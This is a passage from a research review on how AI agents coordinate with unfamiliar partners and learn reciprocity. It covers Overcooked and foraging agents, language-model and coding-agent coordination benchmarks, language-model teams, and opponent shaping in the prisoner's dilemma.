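| **New partner** | Self-play across environments loses part of its score | Self-play across environments gets about half the score of Cross-Environment Co-Play; the single-environment methods fail |

This is the most direct evidence that varied environments are not always enough. Agents trained by self-play across environments handled new goal positions well, so their problem was the partner. One would also expect a score of about half if each training run had settled on its own rule for choosing a goal, such as "the upper one" or "the one on the left", and two such rules agreed about half the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these agents had formed conventions but do not say which ones.

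Agents trained the same way did much better with strangers in the green-squares game than in the foraging game, probably because they could usually tell from distance who should take which square. In the foraging game they have to agree on one goal, and distance may not be enough to decide which if each agent starts closer to a different one.

### Kitchens and people

In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, with self-play across kitchens and with the five single-kitchen methods that had failed in their 100 new layouts. The classic kitchens favoured those five because the two cross-environment methods had not trained in them. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average cross-play score there, and it did best with a partner program that imitates people. It also outscored self-play across kitchens in the 100 new layouts.

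These kitchens come from the generator that Ruhdorfer and colleagues criticised, so the equipment is in new places but the walls are familiar. Gessler and colleagues also showed that agents do better in Overcooked just from having seen many situations, and training with 18 partners exposes an agent to many that it would never reach with its own copy. The foraging game is therefore better evidence about conventions than Overcooked, which is more useful for showing that the method works in a larger task.

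The researchers then recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one round of 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. In both kitchens, teams with a Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other kind. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

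In the new study, the same agent came first in both score and people's ratings, unlike in the earlier study by Jha and colleagues. However, E3T, which had the highest score with people in the earlier study, was not among the six agents tested. The new study also did not include a version of the new agent without the prediction task, so it cannot show which part of the method people benefited from.

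### What the agent knows about its partner

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the agent infers how skilled its partner is. They paired a trained agent with partners saved early, midway and late in training, recorded z at every step, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the partner's training stage from z alone. The predictions were better than chance and improved over the episode, as one would expect if the agent were learning about its partner from experience. They found no such information when they applied the same procedure to an agent trained by self-play across kitchens.

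In rounds with people, the players whom the classifier labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the labels matched experience only loosely. The agent also predicted people's next movements better than chance, and did so more accurately in rounds with higher scores. Skilled players may be more predictable, or rounds may go better when the agent predicts its partner correctly.

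The agent's behavior in one Coordination Ring situation suggests that it uses the information in z. The agent is carrying an onion next to the right-hand pot, which holds one onion, while the upper pot holds two and needs one more. If its partner is well trained, the agent tends to put the onion in the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it more often adds the onion to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

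To check that this was not an isolated case, the team collected thousands of episodes and selected situations that the agent had met more than ten times with partners from every stage. In all five classic kitchens, the agent's choice of action depended on the partner's stage more than expected by chance. The visible situation was the same in each comparison, so the difference must have come from the agent's memory. But memory can also hold other information that varies with skill, such as how long the pair took to reach that situation. A stronger test would be to alter the skill information in z directly and see whether the agent's choice changes.

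The finding also doesn't show that prediction produces this knowledge, because the self-play agent used for comparison had neither the prediction task nor varied partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found that an agent can learn about its partner's abilities without a prediction task. Their Overcooked partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. A linear classifier could identify the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, even for partners the agent had not met in training. When a partner's strengths were swapped halfway through an episode, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

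The information was much weaker in agents that met the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs, weaker even than in agents that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to represent a partner's abilities when this helps them decide what to do. If so, varied partners might have been enough for Zhang and colleagues' agent to pick up skill, and the prediction task may mainly have made the learning faster or more reliable.

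Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how prediction helps. They also note that z captures a partner's broad level of skill better than its specific intentions, so an agent may know that its partner is a beginner but not which pot the beginner is heading for. They suggest separating what z stores about the partner from what it stores about the environment, which might make both easier to interpret.

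### Other ways to add variety or adapt

Three other recent methods aim to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes what partners are rewarded for. Ni and colleagues train several specialists and choose among them with a model of the partner's intentions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) learns a map of possible strategies and locates the partner on it during play. All three teams tested their agents with new partners, but in kitchens where the agents had trained.

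| Method | Source of variety | New partners in tests | New environments in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Partners from separate runs, and generated layouts | Programs and 73 people | Yes, new layouts |
| State-Blocked Coordination | Penalties for entering chosen states | Programs and 40 people | No |
| Selection by inferred intention | Partners with randomly altered rewards | Programs | No |
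| Learned latent strategies | Partners generated from a learned map | Programs and 119 people | No |

**State-Blocked Coordination.** Kang and colleagues keep the layout as it is and penalise partners for entering certain states, such as standing in a particular passage. If s̃ is the blocked state, the partner's reward at each step becomes

reward − α, if the next state is s̃, and the ordinary reward otherwise.

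In practice, the penalty increases gradually as the partner gets closer to the blocked state s̃. A partner that must avoid one passage learns to cook using another route, so each choice of s̃ acts as a "virtual environment" with its own sensible way to play. Blocking something essential, such as the only onion pile, would produce a partner that cannot cook at all. To prevent this, the program estimates how much blocking each state hurts the team's performance and gradually chooses the more harmful ones less often. The main agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. It plays for the ordinary reward and isn't told which states its partner is avoiding.

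State-Blocked Coordination was tested in a game where four agents start in the centre of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. All the methods scored above 940 when teamed with copies of themselves, but in cross-play State-Blocked Coordination scored 957 while the others scored between 77 and 236. In Overcooked, it had the highest cross-play score in four of the five classic kitchens. In Coordination Ring, for example, it scored 316, against 175 for the next best method. In the fifth kitchen, ordinary self-play was slightly ahead (499 to 493). Forty people also scored higher with State-Blocked Coordination than with the other agents, and collided with it less often.

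The method includes a network that predicts the partner's next action. Removing this network lowered the average cross-play score across the five kitchens from 279 to 226, while removing the blocked partners lowered it to 126. In this system, both helped, but the varied partners mattered more.

State-Blocked Coordination took about two and a half hours to train per kitchen, while Kang and colleagues needed 44 hours for one run of self-play across kitchens. For a handful of known kitchens, State-Blocked Coordination is much faster. But it needs a new agent for each kitchen, so at these rates the single run takes less time overall beyond about 18 kitchens, provided that its agent can cope with kitchens it has not seen.

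**Choosing a specialist.** Ni and colleagues, whose game of numbers and letters appeared in the first section, begin by sorting training partners into groups. They treat two pairs of agents as similar if the pairs can exchange members without losing much:

similarity = (total score of the two mixed pairs) / (total score of the two original pairs).

If two pairs each score 200 when playing as usual and 50 when their members are mixed, their similarity is (50 + 50)/(200 + 200) = 0.25, so they would probably end up in different groups. Each group gets its own specialist. During play, one network estimates what the new partner intends, choosing from a list of 44 intentions such as picking up an onion from a pile. Other networks, one for each group, estimate what a member of that group would intend in the same position. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose estimates best match those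 for the new partner.

In six of seven kitchens, this did at least as well as a single agent trained on all the partners. When each cook could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, increasing the pool from 5 partners to 75 helped both approaches but helped the specialists more. However, someone has to write the list of intentions, and Ni and colleagues warn that too little detail could make different strategies look the same.

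**Learned latent strategies.** Li and colleagues identify strategies from recorded play instead of using such a list. They train a network to compress stretches of play into a few numbers from which it can predict a player's next actions, then divide the strategies these numbers represent into groups. The network can generate new partners from any group, and the agent trains with these partners and is told which group each one belongs to.

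With a stranger, the agent has to work out which group the partner belongs to. It gives each group a weight, and after every step it raises the weights of groups that predicted the partner's action well. It then moves all the weights slightly back towards equality, a procedure called fixed share, which helps it adjust faster when a partner changes strategy. For example, a partner might follow one strategy for so long that the weight of another falls to one in a million. If the partner then switches, and each of its actions is eight times as likely under the second strategy, the agent needs seven steps to change its best guess. If fixed share keeps every weight at 5% or above, the agent needs two. When Li and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version of their agent without fixed share failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

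The agent had the highest average score in three of four kitchens when its partners were unfamiliar programs. The exception was a version of Forced Coordination, where a single agent trained on the whole pool did better. In a study with 119 people, teams that included the agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two rival agents.

### Where the variety comes from

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that limited variety in training limits their method, because the agent can prepare only for the kinds of partner in its population and the kinds of kitchen its generator can produce. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their agent can adapt only to strangers who behave somewhat like the players in its training data. Adding more partners from the same training method may not help much if people do things that none of those partners would do.

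One response is to base the variety of partners on people's known limitations. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners using limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. These partners behave broadly like real players, though they vary less. Agents trained with them matched the strongest rival methods in cross-play. These agents did just as well when the test partners were generated by a different procedure, whereas agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary population-based training did worse. The planned human study has not taken place, so it is not yet known whether agents trained this way work better with people.

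## Can language models coordinate in unfamiliar tasks without being trained together?

The agents described so far began with no knowledge and learned to cooperate by practising a game. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can read the rules of a game and reason about a partner before it plays. Researchers use this ability to build text agents, which read a description of the situation and choose one action at a time, and code agents, which read the rules and write a program that then plays without the model.

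Models from around the end of 2025 coordinated badly in both ways, even in tiny games. Newer models that could test and revise their programs achieved the highest cross-play scores on two benchmarks where earlier methods mostly failed.

### A light that means cat or dog

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier models on nine small games. In one of them, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, in either case without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and take 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. If Bob declines to guess, they gain half a point.

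Two players who have agreed that "on" means cat can score 10 every time. Strangers have no reason to prefer this code to its reverse. If half of all partners use each code, signalling earns on average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Removing the wall earns −5 + 10 = 5 with any sensible partner, so Alice should remove it when playing with a stranger.

Most of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was more natural than the other, then chose "on" for cat because that seemed usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

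Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. But they did so less often when the researchers called the signals "red light" and "blue light". These names don't change the game, so the models' success may not have come from understanding it.

The code agents, which wrote their programs in a single pass and never saw them play, seemed even more prone to arbitrary codes. Many listed the animals alphabetically, cat first, and matched them to the signals in order, but they disagreed about which signal came first. Some put "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

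Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short written principle, which was to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace. With this principle, the text agents consistently removed the wall. The researchers also had a language model evolve a principle using two of the games. This second principle was to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and it helped in games that were not used to develop it. This is close to a literal "meta-coordination strategy", because one sentence guides play in many environments.

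Such a principle can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game of the same kind, they kept giving up points to reveal the answer, which guaranteed them 5 points per round, or 50 in total. A pair that risked one signal, saw whether the guess was right and kept to the resulting code would have scored at least −10 + 9 × 10 = 80.

### Writing a partner as a program

Chirra and colleagues let newer models test their programs before submitting them. They use the term "coding agent" for a language model combined with ordinary software for editing and running code. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent records anything it learns about the game in the program or its notes.

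Each run begins in a fresh workspace with a basic template for the program, tools for testing it, and a written description of the rules, the reward, and what each player can see and do. The model writes a policy as code and has it play against itself. It studies the results, records what it tried and whether it worked, and revises the code. It can't see the simulator's source code or use the internet. Within two hours, it submits the version it predicts will do best with an unfamiliar partner. During play, the program runs without the model and acts only on what its own player has observed.

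The researchers instruct the model to produce a policy that works with programs from other runs, but it has no contact with those runs and can measure only self-play, so it never sees the score it is supposed to maximise. They also worded the instructions differently for each run, so that two runs could not match merely because the wording was the same.

To do well, the model has to imagine its partners. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not interpret its program's signals. It revised the program to try a different signal when the partner seemed confused, then tested the change with partners that moved at half speed to check that the program would not mistake slowness for confusion. Both versions scored 180 in self-play, so the model could not have relied on that score alone to guide its revisions.

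### Hidden recipes and hidden colours

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen and the recipe never changes. Gessler and colleagues made the recipe change at random in OvercookedV2, so cooks who see only part of the kitchen have to share information. The cooks lose 20 points for a wrong dish.

The benchmark has three kinds of kitchen, and in each only one cook can see the recipe. In the "grounded" kitchens, that cook can give up 5 points to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, much as Alice can remove the wall. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to work out a code during play by watching which dishes earn points. In the "demo" kitchens, the informed cook can put the right ingredient in a shared pot for the other to copy.

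In Yokai, players have to group cards by colour without seeing all the colours. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint. The pair should end the game only once every colour forms a connected group. Players can see which cards their partner inspected but not the colours, so moving a card can also be a clue.

The table gives each method's self-play score followed by its inter-seed cross-play score. Other-Play, described in the first section, discourages arbitrary conventions by randomly relabelling symmetric options. Chirra and colleagues ran each language model six times, and the scores for the other two methods come from earlier papers.

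| Task | Plain self-play | Other-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
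| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards | 7.5 / 1.6 | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

In most comparisons, the coding agents scored as well, or nearly as well, with a program from another run as with a copy of their own. In the grounded kitchens, agents trained by plain self-play still scored higher with their own copies, presumably because partners that share a private code can avoid using the button, which lowers the score.

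The differences were larger in two harder versions of Yokai. With nine cards and imperfect memory, agents trained with Other-Play scored zero even in self-play, while Astra and Fable averaged 6.5 and 6.9 in cross-play. People averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games. With sixteen cards, agents trained with plain self-play scored zero and both language models averaged 8.0 in cross-play.

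### Better models or more attempts?

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than Hayler and colleagues and also let the models revise their programs. To separate the effects of these two changes, they had three models write programs in a single pass and compared these with the refined versions. Refinement raised the cross-play score in 25 of 30 comparisons. Astra's score in nine-card Yokai, for example, rose from 5.7 to 7.3.

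Scores also depended on how capable the model was. In the simple test-time kitchen, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Astra, averaged only 8 points after refinement, compared with Astra's 155. Even in a single pass, Astra outscored the strongest conventionally trained policy in nine of ten tasks. Refinement occasionally lowered scores, as in the wide test-time kitchen, where Astra's cross-play score fell from 185 to 177.

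The instructions may also have helped, because they told the models not to rely on private conventions that work only when both players use the same policy. This is close to the principle Hayler and colleagues wrote by hand. But that principle helped the earlier code agents little outside two of the games, so the instructions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Hayler and colleagues found no such steady progress among text agents. In the cat-and-dog game, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Yet when Sol wrote a program for the simple grounded kitchen, where the button offers a similar choice, it scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play on its first pass. The tasks and instructions differ too much to compare strictly, but the same model may coordinate better when it plans a whole policy than when it chooses a single move.

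### Working out a code during play

The test-time kitchens most closely resemble the problem of finding a convention with a stranger. Many of the programs handle this problem by changing their signals based on how the partner responds.

One of Fable's programs signals the first recipe with a marker on the top counter, and the second with markers on the middle and bottom counters. If the second signal has been in place for a while and the pot is still empty after 20 steps, or the cook starts with the wrong ingredient, the program switches to a marker on the bottom counter alone, and later to one on the middle counter alone. It switches at most four times in an episode.

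One of Astra's programs keeps a probability for each way the partner might be reading its signals. Suppose there are only two possible readings, both equally likely at first, and the cook then starts the dish that the first reading predicts. The program treats this choice as having probability 0.98 under the first reading and 0.02 under the second. The probability of the first reading becomes

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.98.

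One dish is therefore almost enough evidence to decide. At each such update, the program also mixes its starting probabilities back in with a weight of 15%. Like the fixed-share procedure that Li and colleagues used, this helps the program recover if the partner changes.

The cook can also adapt. If the signal changes while food is already in the pot, Astra's program can treat this as evidence that it chose the wrong ingredient and revise its reading of the signals. Two adaptive players could keep changing at the same moment, as in the green squares game, but cross-play scores of 155 and 172 in the simple kitchen suggest that this rarely lasted long.

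These programs look for a convention instead of assuming one, but the language model wrote each program for a single kitchen. For a new kitchen, it has to read the description and write another program. The model and its tools can therefore handle many environments, but any one program is about as specialised as a conventionally trained agent.

### Following conventions that people wrote

Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game. Chirra and colleagues gave some of the coding agents a written guide to one popular set, H-group Level 1. The guide explains, for example, which card a hint is mainly about and which card a player will normally discard next. The agents had to turn this text into working code.

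The researchers tested the programs with two kinds of outside partner: a bot that Hanabi enthusiasts wrote to follow the H-group conventions, and bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people. For comparison, the table includes Off-Belief Learning, a strong conventional method that prevents private codes by having agents interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. All scores are out of 25.

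| Policy | Cross-play with own method | Bot that follows the conventions | Bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Hybrid trained with Fable's program | 23.98 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning play extremely well with other agents trained the same way and very badly with the convention-following bot. Cross-play scores within one method can therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will play with a partner whose conventions come from elsewhere. The guide raised Fable's score with the convention-following bot by more than five points. With the bots trained on human games, Fable scored slightly lower with the guide than without it, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

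Coding agents still trail trained policies in Hanabi's standard cross-play test. Astra and Fable averaged about 19.5 without the guide, while the best conventional method averaged 24.43. Chirra and colleagues suggest it is hard to write code that tracks what a long series of past moves implies about hidden cards. A trained network can learn to do this from billions of steps of practice.

Their hybrid combines the two. It trains a network by self-play but adds a penalty of

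0.2 × average of −log p(the action the written program would take).

The penalty is small when the network gives the program's action a high probability. The network can still depart from the program, but the penalty favors the program's conventions over new ones. When paired with the convention-following bot, the hybrid scored higher than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

### What the models already knew

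A language model may have read about these games, and even the benchmarks, during training. Chirra and colleagues asked the models to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, describe the difficulty in each and draw the layouts. Fable named all six and Astra named none, and neither drew any layout exactly. Astra's programs still outscored every conventional method in cross-play, so it evidently did not need to recite the benchmark to do well.

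This is weak evidence that Astra had learned nothing relevant, because a model may be able to use knowledge it can't state. A better test used two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 90 and 80 with their own copies but only 31 and 36 in cross-play. Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, and Fable's averaged 64 and 75. Memorised solutions can't explain those results. But the new kitchens use the same game, so they don't test coordination under unfamiliar rules, only in unfamiliar layouts.

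In Hanabi, prior knowledge probably did help. Without the guide, Fable answered most questions about the H-group conventions correctly. One of the programs it wrote without the guide also uses the H-group term "chop" for the card that a partner is likely to discard next. Its score of 14.87 with the convention-following bot may therefore partly reflect conventions it already knew.

### How far does compatibility extend?

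Two runs of Fable don't share notes, but they share the same training, so a signal that Fable chooses in one run may well be the one it chooses in the other. High cross-play scores between such runs show that the model repeatedly makes compatible choices, which is useful, but they don't show that it can work with anyone.

But a shared model doesn't guarantee agreement. GPT-5.2 failed to coordinate with copies of itself in the cat and dog game. When Chirra and colleagues asked their models only to maximise self-play, the more capable ones showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The same models can therefore write either private codes or compatible policies, depending on the goal they are given.

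Pairing models from different companies is a stronger test, because it rules out habits peculiar to one model. Programs written by different models still outscored the best earlier cross-play results in OvercookedV2 and Yokai. The most capable models tended to do best together, and the pairing of OpenAI's Astra with Anthropic's Fable scored highest. But these models probably learned from much of the same public text, and all had instructions to write programs that work with unfamiliar partners. The experiment doesn't show how their programs would do in OvercookedV2 or Yokai with a partner trained only for self-play, which depends on others following its habits.

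Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on shared background when they coordinate with strangers. This is fair, and a model that knows what people usually mean by a gesture has an advantage. It remains unclear how well the model's background matches that of the people it will meet. No people took part in these experiments, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence that models can coordinate safely or effectively with people.

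Other studies have found that mixing models can make coordination worse. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated models had to convey words to each other through text they wrote, and pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of different models made more progress on basic survival tasks than teams of a single model, but earned less of the reward for coordination. So compatibility between model families seems to depend on the task and on how capable the models are.

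### Teams that learn how to discuss a problem

Teams of language models also work on problems where the difficulty is combining partial ideas into a correct answer. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a team can learn reusable rules for doing this. The first team, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, learned from 15 competition mathematics problems. A second team of three other models learned from 25 graduate-level science questions. Pappu and colleagues chose older models because newer ones already solve most of the test problems alone.

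A strategy in this system is a written plan for a conversation. It divides the discussion into phases and specifies who takes part in each, for how many rounds, in what role and with what instructions. In one mathematics strategy, each member proposes a method suited to the problem, then the members pursue different methods and compare the results. In another, they list every condition a valid answer must meet, then check their solutions against the list.

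The team begins with a simple debate followed by a vote. The member that did best on the training problems reads transcripts of earlier attempts, looks for what went wrong and proposes changes. In one case, it found that the team had abandoned during debate correct claims that one member, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had made at the start. It created a new role for that member, reviewing the original solutions and recovering anything the group had wrongly dropped.

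Each training problem gets six rounds of such changes, with up to three new strategies per round. If a strategy solves the problem that prompted it, the team tries it on five other training problems. A separate copy of the model rejects strategies that contain facts or solution steps from a particular problem. The researchers then keep up to ten strategies that complement one another and stop changing them. On a new problem, the team runs all of these strategies, and one member reads the resulting solutions and chooses an answer.

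The table shows average accuracy on test problems. In the "compute-matched" row, the strongest member carries out every role itself, using roughly as much total computation as the team. In the "perfect selection" row, a problem counts as solved if any member solved it independently.

| | Mathematics and physics (5 benchmarks) | Knowledge and logic (3 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% | 65.9% |
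| Compute-matched single model | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection among members' answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Team with learned strategies | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| At least one correct solution from the team | 75.2% | 87.9% |

In mathematics and physics, about ten points of the team's gain over its best member also appeared when one model did all the work, so only the remaining eight points can come from different models interacting. The team's advantage over the single model varied between tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the team scored 60.8% and the single model 43.3%, but both scored 39.4% on the harder HMMT problems.

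Pappu and colleagues emphasise that the team beat perfect selection by solving problems that no member had solved alone. In one HMMT problem, all three members first gave wrong answers. o3-mini had found the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction. The comparison somewhat favours the team, because the team makes an attempt with every strategy, and extra attempts alone can produce correct answers that were missing at first. The transcripts show members correcting each other's work, but not how often these corrections were the reason the team succeeded.

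The second team gained much less. It produced a correct solution to 87.9% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 72.8%. Pappu and colleagues attribute the difference between the teams to how easy correct reasoning is to recognise. To test this, they showed ten other models pairs of the teams' solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Across eight benchmarks, this rate closely tracked the team's improvement over its best member (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

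The explanation is plausible, since members can't build on a good idea if the group mistakes it for a bad one. But the evidence for it is a correlation across eight benchmarks, and nobody has yet tested whether making reasoning easier to check within a single task improves the team's performance.

The strategies carried over to new problems and competitions, and the first team's also carried over from mathematics to physics. The team members stayed the same, so the strategies did not have to work with new partners. Some of the rules depend on who the members are. One rule is to give less weight to "agent 2", which was DeepSeek-V3, when it keeps disagreeing with the others. If a different model were agent 2, this rule might lead the team to discount its best member.

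### Where long tasks break down

In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 agents have 25 to 55 rounds to complete a task in an online role-playing game, whereas solving a competition problem takes a short conversation. In one task, eight agents spread over three regions have to gather wood and ore and bring them to a crafter, who makes a pickaxe. The agents have different skills and starting places, and they can share information only through chat.

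Shu and colleagues mainly tested four models, most of them small: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek R1-70B. Gemini 3 Flash completed the most of the 100 main tasks (52.0%) and DeepSeek R1-70B the fewest (20.0%). Gemini's success rate fell to 24% on 100 variants with changed goals, items and starting places. Stronger models such as Astra or Fable might well do better, so these figures are a poor guide to what they could do.

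When Gemini's agents could not talk, they completed 22.9% of the tasks, and only 17.6% when they were also given a plan written by people. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents following a fixed plan got stuck whenever a step depended on a teammate who had fallen behind, since they couldn't ask what had happened or change the plan. When one agent could read every message and direct the team, success rose to 60.0%. Better communication would therefore prevent some failures, but 40% of the tasks remained unsolved even then.

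Sending more messages did not mean better coordination. GPT-5 Mini sent the most, about 44 per task, but came third of the four. When Shu and colleagues sorted the communication errors in Gemini's games, the largest group, 38%, were outdated or redundant messages. In one, an agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. Another 16% involved confusion about roles, such as asking the wrong agent for coal.

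Shu and colleagues also estimated what share of actions contributed to the outcome, by tracing backwards from the final success. They report 32% for Gemini and conclude that agents waste most of their effort. But this average counts every action in a failed task as useless. Gemini completed 52% of its tasks, and about 61% of its actions in those tasks contributed, which gives an overall average of about 32% (0.52 × 0.61). The low figure therefore mostly reflects how often the team failed, rather than how efficiently it worked when it succeeded.

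## Can agents learn to reciprocate when their interests conflict?

The cooks in Overcooked share a reward. Cooperation is harder to learn when each agent has its own reward and can gain by leaving the other worse off. The standard model of this conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

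| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

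In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so a defection now can be costly later. Suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

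3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ ½.

At δ = ½, both plans earn 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14.

Tit-for-tat is a milder way to reciprocate. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and if δ is high enough, neither can gain by switching strategy alone. But two players who always defect also can't gain by switching alone, since cooperating with such a partner only loses points. Self-interested agents can therefore reach either outcome, and the learning process determines which.

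### Why independent learners defect

Independent learners each adjust their own policy as if the other were a fixed part of the environment. Early in training, both act almost at random, so a partner's choices hardly depend on how the agent has treated it. If the partner cooperates with probability p regardless, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting always earns 1 + p more, so both agents learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating loses a point, and its partner does not reciprocate.

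Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed this in 50 training runs in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and a reward one round later counted 0.96 times as much. That factor is well above one half, which is still the threshold for cooperation with these payoffs, so reciprocity was well worth learning. But the agents averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

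Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make language models greedy, even though they start with cooperative habits from human text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models this way on three two-player dilemmas, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first but stopped during training.

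Independent learning does not always end this way, though. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn to choose among whole strategies instead of single moves. Each strategy sets the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The agents first moved towards always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version of it, and cooperation eventually stayed close to 100%. Their problem was easier because reciprocal strategies were already available and each strategy's reward was its long-run payoff, which includes the effect of any retaliation.

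### Taking the partner's learning into account

An agent can escape mutual defection if it recognises that its behaviour changes what its partner learns. For example, if the agent cooperates only after its partner has, the partner will learn from its own rewards to cooperate. Researchers call this recognition learning-awareness, and its deliberate use opponent shaping.

The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, known as LOLA, is the origin of this research. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy, θ₁, to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given both players' current policies. A LOLA agent instead increases

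V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step would make. This change depends on θ₁, since the partner learns from rewards that the agent's behaviour affects. The update therefore has an extra term, which combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy with how far the agent can bring about that change.

Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of independent learners. Their average payoff was −1.06, close to the −1 for full cooperation. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, both did better than two independent learners, which averaged −1.99 each. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54.

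The researchers also tried a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners picked up coins of either colour, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. That share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour instead of reading the parameters directly.

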